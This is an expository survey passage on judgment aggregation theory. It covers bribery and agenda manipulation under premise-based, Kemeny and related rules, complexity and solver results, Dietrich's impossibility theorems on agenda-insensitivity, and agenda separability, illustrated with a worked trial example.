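|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Expert 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Expert 3 | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Premise-based outcome | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

The first two experts disagree about cult potential, so the third expert's vote decides that question. If the startup persuades her to change that one answer, the committee will conclude that the startup can enter the market. Paying her to change her view of the competition would not affect the result, because the other two experts agree about it.

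Bredereck and Luo proved that with simple clauses a computer can check in polynomial time whether one judge's mistake could change an outcome that matters. Bribery remains NP-hard even when every conclusion has the form "*p* or *q*", with no negations, but for these conclusions it can be solved in polynomial time if the budget is constant. NP-hardness therefore doesn't protect against bribery in the plausible situation where the conclusions are simple and the briber can afford only a few judges.

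### Bribery under the Kemeny rule

Under the premise-based procedure, anyone can quickly check whether a proposed set of bribes works. Under the Kemeny rule, even this check can be hard. De Haan (2017) proved in *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Judgment Aggregation Procedure* that bribery under this rule is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, which contains problems where checking a proposed solution can require solving an NP-complete problem.

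The proof starts from a logical formula with two groups of yes-or-no variables. The question is whether some setting of the first group makes the formula true *whatever* the setting of the second. De Haan translates this into a panel of three judges and a briber who can pay one of them:

1. The agenda has questions for the first group of variables. Two of the judges give opposite answers to all of these, so the bribed judge's answers settle them.
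2. The second group of variables does not appear on the agenda, but it affects which answers are consistent.
3. The briber wants a "yes" on one further question. Both of the other judges say "no", so the panel will also say "no" if that is consistent with its other answers.
4. Consistency forces a "yes" only if the formula is true under every setting of the second group. The bribe therefore works exactly when the bribed judge's answers solve the original puzzle.

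Before the bribe, the three judges in this construction can be ordered from left to right so that, on every question, those who say "yes" are all on one side. When an odd number of judges can be ordered this way, the majority's answers are always consistent and the Kemeny outcome is easy to compute. A briber may therefore know the current verdict but still find it very hard to work out how to change it.

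This is again a worst-case result, and de Haan notes that bribery may be easy in restricted settings. Don's trial is one such setting. If Alyson takes a bribe to answer "no" to everything, a majority answers "no" to each question. These majority answers are consistent, so the Kemeny rule acquits Don outright.

### How far solvers get

Conati and colleagues extended the Σ₂ᵖ result to four other rules and then wrote a program to attack all five. They use a *MaxSAT solver*, a general-purpose program that satisfies a list of compulsory constraints while violating as few optional ones as possible. For the Kemeny rule, the optional constraints represent agreement with the judges, so the cost of an outcome is its total number of disagreements. The program works in a loop:

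1. It looks for bribes, together with the cheapest consistent outcome that contains the wanted answers. If there is none, it reports that bribery is impossible.
2. It keeps those bribes and looks for the cheapest outcome that *lacks* a wanted answer.
3. If this rival outcome costs more, the bribes work. If it costs the same or less, they fail, because the rule could return the rival.
4. After a failure, the program adds a constraint that excludes the failed bribes and starts again.

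A simple version of step 4 excludes only the bribes that have just failed, and there may be exponentially many left to try. The stronger version uses the rival outcome to exclude many useless bribes at once. Under the Kemeny rule, for example, it requires the bribed judges to disagree with the rival often enough from then on to keep it from winning.

The researchers tested the program on 405 cases based on PrefLib, a public library of preference data, limiting each to 30 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. In one test, one known voter could lie to make her favorite candidate come first in every tied outcome. This is formally the same as bribery when only one particular judge will take money.

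| Rule | The panel adopts a consistent set that | Solved, simple version | Solved, strong version | Lies proved useless, strong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | has the fewest total disagreements with the judges | 61 | 89 | 28 |
| Slater | departs from the majority on the fewest questions | 56 | 169 | 103 |
| MaxHamming | keeps the largest disagreement with any one judge as small as possible | 32 | 44 | 15 |
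| Young | fits the majority after removing as few judges as possible to make it consistent | 43 | 241 | 201 |
| Dodgson | fits the majority after changing as few individual answers as possible to make it consistent | 46 | 55 | 10 |

The stronger version is more useful for showing that a panel is safe than for attacking it. Under the Kemeny rule, it found a successful lie in 61 cases, compared with 58 for the simple version, but it proved that no lie would work in 28 cases, compared with 3. Such a proof has to rule out every possible lie, while a search can find a successful one by luck. The stronger version still left 316 of the 405 Kemeny cases unsolved after half an hour.

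For the bribery test, Conati and colleagues removed the first voter and made that voter's favorite the briber's goal. Each remaining voter was open to bribes with a probability of 0.2 or 0.5, and the briber could pay only one of them. The cases were again easiest under the Slater and Young rules. The experiments do not establish a panel size above which bribery becomes impractical, because the data come from very different settings and size alone does not predict the running time. The experiments also did not test larger budgets. Conati and colleagues expect that both the hardness results and the algorithms can be extended to control.

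## When does adding or removing a question change the other answers?

A chair who cannot replace or pay the judges may still be able to choose which questions they vote on. This can change a verdict in two ways. In an *explicit reversal*, a question stays on the agenda, but the panel answers it differently because the chair has added or removed other questions. In an *implicit reversal*, the chair removes a question and gets the panel to accept other answers that together entail the opposite of what it would have decided.

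The distinction comes from *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich 2013), which assumes that every judge has a fixed opinion on each question the chair might ask. If the choice of questions also influenced the judges' opinions, the chair would have another means of control, which this theory leaves out.

### The central bank's forecast

In Dietrich's example, the three members of a central bank's board are due to vote on whether prices will rise. The chair knows that two of them think prices won't rise, but he wants the board to conclude that they will, perhaps because he expects inflation himself or wants higher interest rates. So he replaces the question with two others, whether GDP will grow and whether growth implies inflation.

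| Proposition | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Board's majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices will rise (removed by the chair) | yes | no | no | no |
| GDP will grow (added) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Growth implies inflation (added) | yes | yes | no | yes |

Both new propositions pass by two votes to one, and together they entail that prices will rise. "Growth implies inflation" is false here only if GDP grows and prices don't rise, so Member 2, who expects no growth, has to accept it. Member 1 is the only one who accepts both propositions and the only one who expects inflation.

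The chair has to remove the original question as well as add the new ones in its place. If the board voted on all three, it would still say no to inflation, and its answers would openly contradict each other. He also needs at least two replacement questions. If a single proposition entailed inflation, everyone who accepted it would expect inflation too, so the proposition could not win a majority unless inflation did.

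The plan depends on knowing the votes. If a majority had rejected growth, the board's answers would have left inflation open. The example therefore falls outside Dietrich's own formal condition against implicit reversals, which compares two agendas only on propositions that both settle whatever the panel answers. The condition does cover Don's trial, because the answers about the money (*a*) and the evidence (*e*) always settle his guilt (*g*). The court acquits him if it votes only on *g*, but its answers imply his guilt if it votes only on *a* and *e*.

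An implicit reversal can even go against a unanimous panel. All three employees opposed giving up a pay rise for a safety device, but they would have approved it if they had voted only on the three premises. Dietrich considers such cases particularly bad because they overrule everybody.

### Why majority voting allows only implicit reversals

Question-by-question majority satisfies independence, so the board rejects inflation whenever it votes on inflation, whatever other questions are on the agenda. The chair can remove the inflation question, but he cannot change the board's answer to it by adding or removing other questions.

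Independence protects the answer only if the panel also uses the same standard on every agenda. Suppose a board decides by simple majority when it has few questions and requires unanimity when it has many. This rule satisfies independence on each agenda, but the chair can defeat a popular proposal by adding enough other questions. Rules that block explicit reversals therefore also need some consistency between agendas. Almost no usable rules block implicit reversals too.

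### Dropping a question from Don's trial

The Kemeny rule doesn't satisfy independence, so it allows explicit reversals. With all three questions on the agenda, the judges' own sets tie at a total distance of 4, and one of the three convicts Don. Baumeister and colleagues have the chief judge, Zoe, break the tie by dropping the question about the money. Guilt still requires that Don suppressed relevant evidence, which leaves three consistent sets of answers:

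| Candidate outcome (*e*, *g*) | Distance to Alyson | Distance to Bill | Distance to Cadi | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| yes, no | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| no, no | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

There is now a single winner, which accepts the evidence and acquits Don. It also implies an answer to the question Zoe removed. If Don suppressed relevant evidence but isn't guilty, the sum cannot have been considerable, although two of the three judges think it was.

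Dropping the question of guilt has the opposite effect. The court then votes only on the two premises, and accepting both has a total distance of 2, compared with 3 or more for any other combination of answers. Don's guilt follows from the two accepted premises, even though the court did not vote on it.

### Asking the same question twice

Zoe can also change the verdict by adding a question that tells the court nothing new. Don goes to prison for five years if and only if he is guilty, so "Must Don go to prison for five years?" is logically equivalent to *g*, and every judge answers both in the same way. The Kemeny rule nevertheless counts a disagreement about guilt twice once both are on the agenda. The table shows the total distances when the court asks some of its questions in two forms:

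| Candidate outcome (*a*, *e*, *g*) | Each question once | *g* twice | *a* twice | *a* and *e* twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| no, yes, no | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| yes, no, no | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| no, no, no | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Adding one copy of *g* leaves only acquitting outcomes, at 5 against 6. Adding a copy of *a* alone leaves guilt and acquittal tied. Adding copies of both *a* and *e* makes guilt the only winner, at 6 against 7.

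The majority's answers (yes, yes, no) contradict each other, so any consistent outcome must override the majority on at least one question. Overriding a majority adds its margin to the total distance once for each time the question appears on the agenda. Here every margin is 1, so the outcome with the smallest total distance overrides the majority on whichever question appears least often. If a question is removed, overriding its majority adds nothing to the distance, which is why Bill's answers won when Zoe dropped the question about the money.

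On a larger panel, the chair may need more copies. Suppose there are nine judges, each premise passes by six votes to three, and guilt fails by five votes to four. The Kemeny rule convicts, because overriding the majority on guilt adds only 1 disagreement with the judges' votes, while overriding it on a premise adds 3. To secure an acquittal, Zoe must put the question of guilt four times, so that a conviction adds 4 disagreements.

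With enough copies of *g*, the outcome always follows the majority on guilt, as it would under the conclusion-based procedure. Enough copies of *a* and *e* have the same effect as the premise-based procedure. A chair who can add copies freely can therefore choose between the two procedures without openly changing the rule.

When the court repeats a question, the agenda keeps the same *scope*, which Dietrich defines as the set of propositions that the panel's answers settle, whatever those answers are. Agendas with the same scope are *equivalent*, meaning that they pose the same decision problem in different ways. The agenda with only *a* and *e*, the original agenda, and the agenda with a second version of *g* are all equivalent. Yet the Kemeny rule leads to Don's conviction on the first, a tie on the second and his acquittal on the third.

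Removing exact duplicates before the vote would not solve the problem. Zoe could ask whether exactly one of the two premises holds, which isn't equivalent to any question already on the agenda. Alyson says no, while Bill and Cadi say yes. Reaching a guilty verdict now means overriding this new majority too, so its total rises to 6, while Bill's and Cadi's sets have totals of 5 each. This has the same effect as copying *g*.

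Repeated questions are also useful in proofs. De Haan uses them to show that manipulation and bribery under the Kemeny rule remain just as hard when the agenda has no separate logical constraint. The proof puts many reworded versions of the constraint on the agenda as ordinary questions and has every judge accept all of them. An outcome that violated the constraint would then be too far from the judges' answers to win.

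Some changes in the other answers are defensible. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) reports the objection that independence is unnatural because it makes a panel disregard the logical relations between its questions. The judges' views about the money bear on Don's guilt, so a court that considers them may have good reason to reach a different verdict. But this argument does not justify a change caused by adding a copy of a question, because the judges' answers to the copy add no information. A panel that repeats a question to show its importance could give it an explicit weight instead. Near-identical tasks in an AI benchmark can similarly distort a ranking.

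### How hard it is to find the right agenda

de Haan turned the choice of questions into two decision problems. Both start from a list Φ of possible questions, the judges' opinions on all of them, and a set *L* of answers that the chair wants.

- *Control by adding issues:* the panel already has an agenda Φ′, and the chair may add any other questions from the list.
- *Control by deleting issues:* the panel starts with the whole list, and the chair may remove any questions outside a protected set Φ′.

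A question may be protected because the chair has influence over only one theme, or because removing a politically sensitive question would cause controversy. Whether adding or removing questions, the chair looks for an agenda Φ″ such that Φ′ ⊆ Φ″ ⊆ Φ and every Kemeny outcome on Φ″ contains *L*. The two problems are therefore formally identical, as de Haan points out, although in practice the protected set may be empty while an existing agenda normally isn't.

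The chair may make any number of changes, but the final agenda must include every question on which she wants an answer. De Haan's problems therefore cover only explicit results, so a chair who convicts Don by dropping the question of guilt has not succeeded. De Haan also considers only the exact goal in this version, because counting disagreements for the improvement goal requires a fixed set of questions.

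Both problems are complete for Σ₂ᵖ, like bribery under the Kemeny rule. This remains true if the chair needs only one of the tied outcomes to contain *L*, and if she may delete any question. The problems are hard because the number of possible agendas doubles with every optional question, and checking even one agenda can require solving an NP-complete problem.

de Haan's proof makes the chair solve a logical puzzle by choosing an agenda. Take the formula "*x* or *y*" and ask whether some setting of *x* makes it true whatever *y* is. (Setting *x* to true does.) The corresponding panel has three judges. Its compulsory questions are *z*, to which the chair wants a yes, and two groups of three filler questions. The chair may also add *x*, *x′* or both, while *y* never appears on the agenda. All the judges accept *x* and *x′*, only one accepts *z*, and each accepts a different filler question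 in each group. A set of answers is consistent in either of two cases:

- *x* and *x′* are both true, and each filler group contains at least one yes.
- Exactly one of *x* and *x′* is true, and *z* is true if the formula is true.

The best total distances for a yes and a no on *z* depend on which questions the chair adds:

| Questions added | Best total with yes on *z* | Best total with no on *z* | Panel's answer to *z* |
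|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 7 | no |
| *x* | 8 | 9 | yes |
| *x′* | 8 | 7 | no |
| *x* and *x′* | 10 | 9 | no |

If the chair adds only *x*, the panel can accept it and treat *x′* as false. The formula is then true whatever *y* is, so the answer to *z* must be yes. The panel could avoid this by making *x* and *x′* both true, but that would mean overriding a majority in each filler group, which departs further from the judges' answers than accepting *z* does. If the chair adds only *x′*, the panel can treat *x* as false. Then *y* can be false too, which makes the formula false and lets the panel follow the majority against *z*. Adding both questions also fails, because rejecting either one would override a unanimous answer.

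Choosing between *x* and *x′* therefore sets the truth value of *x*. With many such pairs, the chair must find values for all these variables at once that make the formula true for every setting of the variables that never appear on the agenda.

However, a short agenda gives little protection against control. Ten optional questions allow only 1,024 agendas. If the panel's outcomes are easy to compute, a chair who knows the judges' opinions can check every agenda, and in Don's trial she can do it by hand.

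### How other rules respond

Adding questions can also reverse the verdict under the premise-based procedure. If guilt is the only question, the judges vote on it directly and acquit Don. If Zoe adds the questions about the money and the evidence as premises, both pass and the court must convict. Copies of questions have no effect under this procedure, because the judges vote the same way on a copied premise and the conclusion still follows logically. Removing a premise can leave the verdict unsettled. Without the question about the money, the court accepts the evidence but cannot infer whether Don is guilty. If it then votes on guilt directly, it acquits him.

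Baumeister and colleagues also describe *sequential rules*, under which a panel takes its questions in a fixed order and decides each by majority vote unless its earlier answers already imply an answer. Suppose the court considers the evidence and then guilt. It accepts the evidence, which leaves guilt open, and then acquits Don by two votes to one. If Zoe inserts the question about the money between them, the court answers yes, and guilt now follows from the two earlier answers. She can undo this by putting the question about prison first. The court then rejects prison, accepts the evidence, and must conclude that the sum was not considerable. Under these rules a copy matters because of its position on the agenda, and a copy at the end would change nothing.

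Duddy and Piggins's alternative to the Kemeny rule's distance counts logically coherent changes of mind, and it also ignores copies. A judge who changes her mind about guilt also changes her answer about prison, so the two still count as one change. Deleting a question can still change the other answers, though. Don is convicted on the original agenda, but when Zoe drops the question about the money, Bill's answers have a total distance of 2 and the others have 3, so Don goes free.

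The questions in all these examples are logically connected to the verdict. Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016), in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, asked which rules also let unrelated questions affect each other's answers. A rule is *agenda separable* if, whenever an agenda splits into logically independent parts, the panel can decide each part separately and combine the results without changing the outcome. This is weaker than independence, because connected questions may still influence each other. Lang and colleagues proved that the Kemeny, Slater and Dodgson rules are agenda separable. Under these rules, a chair cannot change the other answers by adding logically unrelated questions, and a judge cannot affect one part of the agenda by lying about another.

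The MaxHamming rule, which considers only the judge who disagrees most with an outcome, is not agenda separable. Lang and colleagues illustrate the general idea with people who label photographs by location. In a smaller version of their case, three labellers answer one question about a first photograph and two about a second:

| | First photo: Paris? | Second photo: Colosseum? | Second photo: Spanish Steps? |
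|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Labeller 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Labeller 3 | no | no | no |

If Paris is the only question, yes and no tie, because either answer disagrees with at least one labeller. With all three questions, the only winner is "no, yes, no", which disagrees with each labeller exactly once. Labellers 2 and 3 give opposite answers to both questions about the second photograph, so every outcome disagrees with at least one of them there. Both also reject Paris, so any outcome that accepts it disagrees with one of them at least twice. Adding the two questions about Rome therefore changes the answer on Paris from a tie to no.

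## Can any voting rule be immune to the choice of questions?

Question-by-question majority voting prevents explicit reversals but can produce contradictory answers, whereas the Kemeny rule keeps the answers consistent but allows explicit reversals. Dietrich asked whether any rule can return consistent answers that the chair cannot reverse by changing the agenda. The answer depends on which reversals the rule must prevent and how the questions are connected, but on most agendas, strong protection requires letting a single judge decide the outcome.

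### A rule for every agenda

An aggregation rule belongs to one agenda, so it cannot describe what happens when the agenda changes. Dietrich therefore studies an *aggregation system*, which assigns a rule to every *feasible* agenda, meaning every agenda the chair is able to set. The rules may differ. A court could use majority voting when it faces one question and the Kemeny rule when it faces three. The theorems rest on these assumptions:

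- There are at least three judges, with fixed and consistent opinions on everything the chair might ask.
- Every rule accepts any profile and returns one complete and consistent judgment set, so a rule that can tie needs a tie-breaker.
- A rule uses only the judges' answers to the questions on its own agenda.
- If a feasible agenda settles a question, the chair could also put that question alone.

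Dietrich then defines three conditions on the system. *Basic agenda-insensitivity* means that the panel gives the same answer to any question that two feasible agendas share, which rules out explicit reversals. *Full agenda-insensitivity* extends this to everything in the scope of both agendas, including propositions that the panel's answers settle only by implication. *Focal agenda-insensitivity* protects only the propositions that every judge accepts. It would stop a chair from getting the safety device approved when all three employees oppose it.

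The table gives the conditions equivalent to each demand and the rules that remain. *Unanimity preservation* means that if all judges hold the same judgment set, the panel adopts it. Under a *dictatorial* rule, the panel always adopts the answers of one particular judge. A *constant* rule returns the same answers whatever the judges think.

| Demand | Equivalent conditions | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
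| Basic | independence and coherence | with unanimity preservation, only dictatorial ones on strongly connected agendas |
| Full | independence on the scope and strong coherence | only dictatorial or constant ones on agendas with more than one question |
| Focal, with unanimity preservation | implicit consensus preservation | many |
| Basic and focal, with unanimity preservation | independence, coherence and implicit consensus preservation | only dictatorial ones on agendas that have more than two questions and are not nested |

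### What each demand requires

The proofs compare each agenda with one that contains a single question. If the answer about Don's guilt cannot depend on the agenda, it must match the answer the court would give if guilt were the only question. That answer can depend only on who votes for guilt and who votes against. The same must therefore hold on every other agenda that includes the question, and this property is called independence.

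*Coherence* links the rules for different agendas. When the chair adds questions, the new outcome must contain the old one for at least some opinions the judges might hold on the added questions. A board that decides by simple majority on short agendas and by unanimity on long ones violates this. Independence and coherence together are also sufficient for immunity. Coherence makes the old and new answers match for some opinions on the added questions, and independence extends the match to all such opinions, because the judges' answers to other questions cannot affect the outcome on the original ones.

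Full insensitivity requires stronger versions of both conditions. Under *independence on the scope*, the panel's position on any proposition it settles, whether stated or implied, depends only on which judges accept that proposition. *Strong coherence* applies whenever the new agenda's scope includes the old one's, even if none of the old questions remains. Two agendas that pose the same problem in different words must then produce equivalent verdicts.

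Suppose the chair asks only about a proposition that all the judges accept. Unanimity preservation makes the panel accept it, and the focal demand then requires the panel to accept it on every other feasible agenda that settles it. Dietrich calls this requirement *implicit consensus preservation*. For example, Alyson, Bill and Cadi all accept the statement "Alyson is right on every question, or Bill is, or Cadi is". A complete set of answers is consistent with that statement only if it matches one of their three sets. The panel must therefore always adopt some judge's whole judgment set, although it may follow different judges in different cases.

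A panel could do this by adopting the answers of the judge with the smallest total distance to the others. In Don's trial all three judges tie, and if ties go to Alyson, the court convicts. When Zoe drops the question about the money, Bill has the smallest total distance and Don goes free. This rule preserves unanimous agreements but still allows explicit reversals.

### Why full immunity leaves one judge in charge

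The result on full insensitivity comes from Dietrich's *Judgment aggregation: (im)possibility theorems* (2006). The proof treats a complete judgment set as a single statement, the conjunction of all its answers. Independence on the scope applies to that statement too, so whether the panel adopts Bill's set can depend only on which judges hold exactly that set.

Call a group *winning* for a judgment set if the panel adopts the set whenever exactly that group holds it. With at least two distinct questions there are at least three consistent sets, and a compact version of the argument goes as follows:

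1. If the panel ever adopts a set that no judge holds, it must adopt that set whenever no judge holds it. No group can then win for any other set, so the rule is constant.
2. Otherwise the panel always adopts a set that some judge holds. If a winning group moves together to a new set while the other judges all stay with theirs, the others still lose. The same groups therefore win for every set.
3. Now split a winning group in two, give each part a different set, and give everyone outside the group a third. The outsiders lose, so exactly one of the two parts wins.
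4. Splitting the winning part again and again eventually leaves one judge, who is the dictator.

This argument needs independence only for complete judgment sets. Dietrich (2006) shows that this limited independence is enough to stop *logical agenda manipulation*, in which the chair rewords the agenda without changing its scope, but such protection requires less. In *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008) demanded only that equivalent framings lead to equivalent verdicts. They found reasonable rules that achieve this, though these rules do not treat the judges equally. For example, rewording does not affect a rule that adopts the complete set shared by the most judges, but in Don's trial no two judges share a set, so the rule needs a tie-breaker.

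### Combining basic and focal protection

A chair may be unable to exploit every implication, so a panel might settle for a rule that prevents only explicit reversals and reversals of unanimous views. Don's trial shows why this also leads to dictatorship. Implicit consensus preservation requires the court to adopt the answers of Alyson, Bill or Cadi. Suppose it adopts Bill's.

Bill is the only judge who considers the sum trivial, so he has won alone. Cadi alone dismisses the evidence and Alyson alone finds Don guilty, and both have lost. It remains to show that the same groups win on every question. Suppose Bill says yes to both premises while the other two say no to both. All three then agree that the premises have the same answer, so the court must answer them alike. Bill alone therefore wins on one premise exactly when he alone wins on the other. Similar comparisons link all three questions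 and their negations. Bill therefore always wins when he stands alone, and neither colleague ever does, so the court follows Bill on every question.

The argument works on any agenda with three propositions that are consistent together whenever exactly one of them is reversed. Here they are *a*, *e* and ¬*g*, the majority's answers. Dietrich proves that every agenda with more than two questions contains such a trio unless it is nested. The questions can be unrelated. If three judges each reject a different one of three such propositions, majority voting accepts all three, although every judge believes that at least one is false.

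### Nested agendas

An agenda is *nested* if its propositions form a chain in which each one entails the next. Dietrich gives the example of a bank's board that considers whether prices will grow by at most *x* percent, for several values of *x*. Anyone who accepts "at most 1 percent" must also accept "at most 2 percent".

| | At most 1% | At most 2% | At most 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 expects 1% | yes | yes | yes |
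| Member 2 expects 2% | no | yes | yes |
| Member 3 expects 4% | no | no | no |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

Each member's answers switch from no to yes at one point in the chain. The majority switches at the median member's point, so the board adopts that member's whole judgment set. (With an even number of members, the board can leave one out to avoid ties.) Majority voting is therefore consistent here and meets both the basic and the focal demand. The chair can add or remove thresholds without changing the board's other answers.

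Agendas with only two questions are exempt for a simpler reason. A majority of judges supports each of the panel's two answers, and any two majorities share at least one judge, so at least one judge gave both of the panel's answers.

Neither exception gives full protection. In the table, the board's answers imply that prices will grow by more than 1 but at most 2 percent. Two of the three members reject that statement, so the board would reject it too if the chair asked about it directly.

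### Strongly connected agendas

Basic protection alone is possible in Don's trial if the court answers yes to a question only when all the judges do. The court then accepts guilt exactly when it accepts both premises, so its answers are always consistent. It can apply the same rule to any selection of the three questions. Don goes free, but the court also answers no on the money and the evidence, even though two judges answered yes to each.

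Zoe can break this rule by also asking whether at least one of the premises is true. All three judges say yes, so the court would have to say yes too, even though it rejects both premises. Choosing a different rule doesn't solve the problem, because the extra question makes the agenda *strongly connected*. A theorem of Dietrich and List and of Dokow and Holzman shows that only dictatorial rules satisfy independence and unanimity preservation on such agendas.

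A strongly connected agenda meets two conditions:

- *Path-connectedness:* a chain of conditional entailments leads from any proposition to any other. One proposition conditionally entails another if it does so with the help of other agenda propositions, which must be consistent with the first proposition and with the negation of the second.
- *Pair-negatability:* the agenda contains an inconsistent set that becomes consistent if any member is removed, and also if some two members are negated.

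On the original agenda, a yes can force a no, because the evidence point must fail if Don is innocent and the sum was considerable. But a no can never force a yes. The added question allows a no to force a yes, because the evidence point must hold if at least one premise holds and the sum was trivial. The other condition is already met, since {*a*, *e*, ¬*g*} becomes consistent when both *a* and *e* are reversed.

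Rankings of three or more options also form strongly connected agendas, because "*x* is better than *y*" and "*y* is better than *z*" together entail "*x* is better than *z*". For these agendas, the theorem reduces to Arrow's theorem about voting. A smaller agenda also has a dictator if the chair could extend it to a strongly connected one, because coherence makes the larger agenda's dictator decide the smaller one too.

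Researchers have since extended these results to other kinds of judgment. *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (2023) studies how groups turn their members' degrees of belief into yes-or-no beliefs, and identifies the agendas on which an oligarchy, a fixed group of members, must decide. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) extends the dictatorship result to statements about what is possible or necessary. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) applies the theorems to vague language, with different perspectives in place of judges.

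### Which premise to give up

Dietrich acknowledges that independence, which makes a panel disregard the links between its questions, is as controversial as Arrow's corresponding condition for elections. But basic insensitivity implies independence, so anyone who rejects independence must accept that adding some questions may change the answers to others. The disagreement is then about which of these changes are legitimate.

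Dietrich's 2006 paper suggests requiring independence only for the premises, which leads to a general version of the premise-based procedure. This procedure works if the premises are logically independent of each other. A chair can then add conclusions without affecting the answers to the premises, but whoever decides which questions count as premises gains power over the verdict. The panel may also overrule a unanimous view about a conclusion, as in the safety device case. Mongin instead required independence only for atomic propositions, those without logical connectives. Lang and colleagues report that this still conflicts with respecting unanimity on some agendas.

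Implicit consensus preservation protects the same agreements however the chair words the agenda. The usual unanimity principle covers only propositions on the agenda, so rewording the questions changes which agreements count. But implicit consensus preservation is also very restrictive. Twenty unconnected yes-or-no questions allow 1,048,576 sets of answers, and a panel of nine judges would have to choose from at most nine of them. If the judges make mistakes on different questions, the majority could be right about all twenty while no single judge is, and the panel would not be allowed to adopt the majority's answers. Majority voting on unconnected questions is consistent and allows no explicit reversals, so the dictatorship result there is better explained by the strength of this condition than by a defect in majority voting.

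Limiting the feasible agendas can also help. If a court must always answer the same three questions, the chair has no choice to make, so any rule is immune. If the chair may put at most two questions at a time, majority voting meets the basic and focal demands on every feasible agenda, but implicit reversals like the one in Don's trial remain possible.

### Protecting unrelated questions

Agenda separability is a weaker condition, requiring only that logically independent parts of an agenda do not affect each other. It is enough to prevent both explicit and implicit reversals if the chair may add or remove questions only in whole groups, each logically independent of all the others.

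Lang and colleagues list several agenda separable rules besides the Kemeny, Slater and Dodgson rules. The *ranked agenda* rule accepts answers in order of their support and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. The *maximum Condorcet* rule keeps a consistent set of the majority's answers to which no other majority answer can be added without contradiction. Duddy and Piggins's alternative to the Kemeny rule is also agenda separable. The Young rule is not, because removing a judge to resolve a contradiction in one set of questions also removes that judge's vote on all the others.

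Some *scoring rules* also qualify. A scoring rule awards points to each answer and chooses the consistent set of answers with the most points. In *A weakening of independence in judgment aggregation* (2014), Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic stated that every scoring rule is agenda separable. In their 2016 paper, they claimed this only for rules under which an answer's points depend solely on its own part of the agenda.

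Tie-breaking can undo the protection. Suppose one judge says yes to two unrelated questions and another says no to both. If the tie-breaker picks "no" when either question stands alone but "yes, yes" when they appear together, combining the questions reverses both answers. The tie-breaker must therefore also treat independent sets of questions separately.

Lang and colleagues also studied a stricter version for parts of an agenda that share some questions but are otherwise unconnected. If the panel would give the same answers to the shared questions in both parts, combining the parts should not change the panel's answers. The maximum Condorcet and ranked agenda rules meet this requirement, but the Kemeny rule does not. Their counterexample can be retold as a burglary case in which three judges consider whether Paul broke in, whether the alarm was off, whether a window was open, and whether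 Paul's guilt would imply each of those last two facts.

| | Paul broke in | If Paul did, the alarm was off | If Paul did, a window was open | Alarm off | Window open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The majority's answers contradict each other, and every majority has a margin of one. The Kemeny rule therefore overrides as few of them as possible. It can clear Paul, which overrides one majority, or accept that the alarm was off and the window open, which overrides two. It clears Paul. Now the chair adds the same three questions about other suspects, and the judges answer them in the same pattern:

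| Suspects on the agenda | Majorities overridden by clearing them all | Majorities overridden by accepting both facts | Kemeny outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 1 | 2 | Paul is cleared |
| Paul and Sarah | 2 | 2 | tie |
| Paul, Sarah and Tom | 3 | 2 | all three broke in |

Lang and colleagues take the example only as far as the tie. Adding a third suspect turns the tie into an explicit reversal of the answers about Paul, the alarm and the window. The two rules that pass the stricter test resolve this case no better. They already leave the shared questions open when Paul is the only suspect, so the test does not apply.

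Agenda separability gives no protection when the questions are about how to rank three or more options, because such an agenda has no independent parts. It does apply to some elections, such as one where voters must choose an equal number of men and women for a committee, because votes about the men cannot affect which women win. When an agenda splits into small unrelated parts, the panel can also compute the outcome quickly by treating each part separately.

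### Collecting every answer in advance

Research on rankings offers a reply to the pessimistic reading of these theorems. Vannucci (2022), in *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation*, argues that independence is needed only if voters state their preferences after someone has fixed the agenda. If they rank all the admissible options while the agenda is being set, the group can compute a single collective ranking, and the agenda determines only which part of it the group uses. This makes every rule that produces a full ranking immune to the choice of agenda, including rules that treat voters equally and respect unanimity. Some of these rules also give voters no reason to lie, if each voter prefers collective rankings closer to their own.

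The same method would protect Don's trial. The court could collect answers to all three questions, apply the Kemeny rule with a fixed tie-breaker, and announce only the answers Zoe asks for. Dropping the question about the money would no longer affect the verdict. All the announced answers would come from one consistent set, so implicit reversals would also disappear. This does not contradict Dietrich's theorems, because they assume that the outcome depends only on answers to questions on the agenda, while here the outcome on a short agenda also depends on answers to questions outside it.

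Voters have to supply more information under this approach, and the collective ranking may be hard to compute. The rules Vannucci recommends can also end in a stalemate, in which the group is indifferent between two options even though every voter prefers the same one. Most importantly, somebody still has to decide which options or questions are admissible, and Vannucci assumes that a separate procedure does this. If Zoe drew up the court's full list herself, she could include the question of guilt twice, and the Kemeny rule would acquit Don whatever she later chose to announce.

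## Can merging questions, or dividing judges into groups, reverse every answer?

A chair cannot change a majority's answers to unconnected questions by adding or removing others, but she may still get her way by merging questions into a *bundle*, to which each judge must give a single yes or no. In this example, five judges consider three unconnected questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | All three in one bundle |
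|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | no | no | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | no | no | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Judge 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Judge 5 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Yes votes | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Each question fails on its own by three votes to two. Judges 3, 4 and 5 each support two of the three questions, so they approve the bundle, and all three questions pass.

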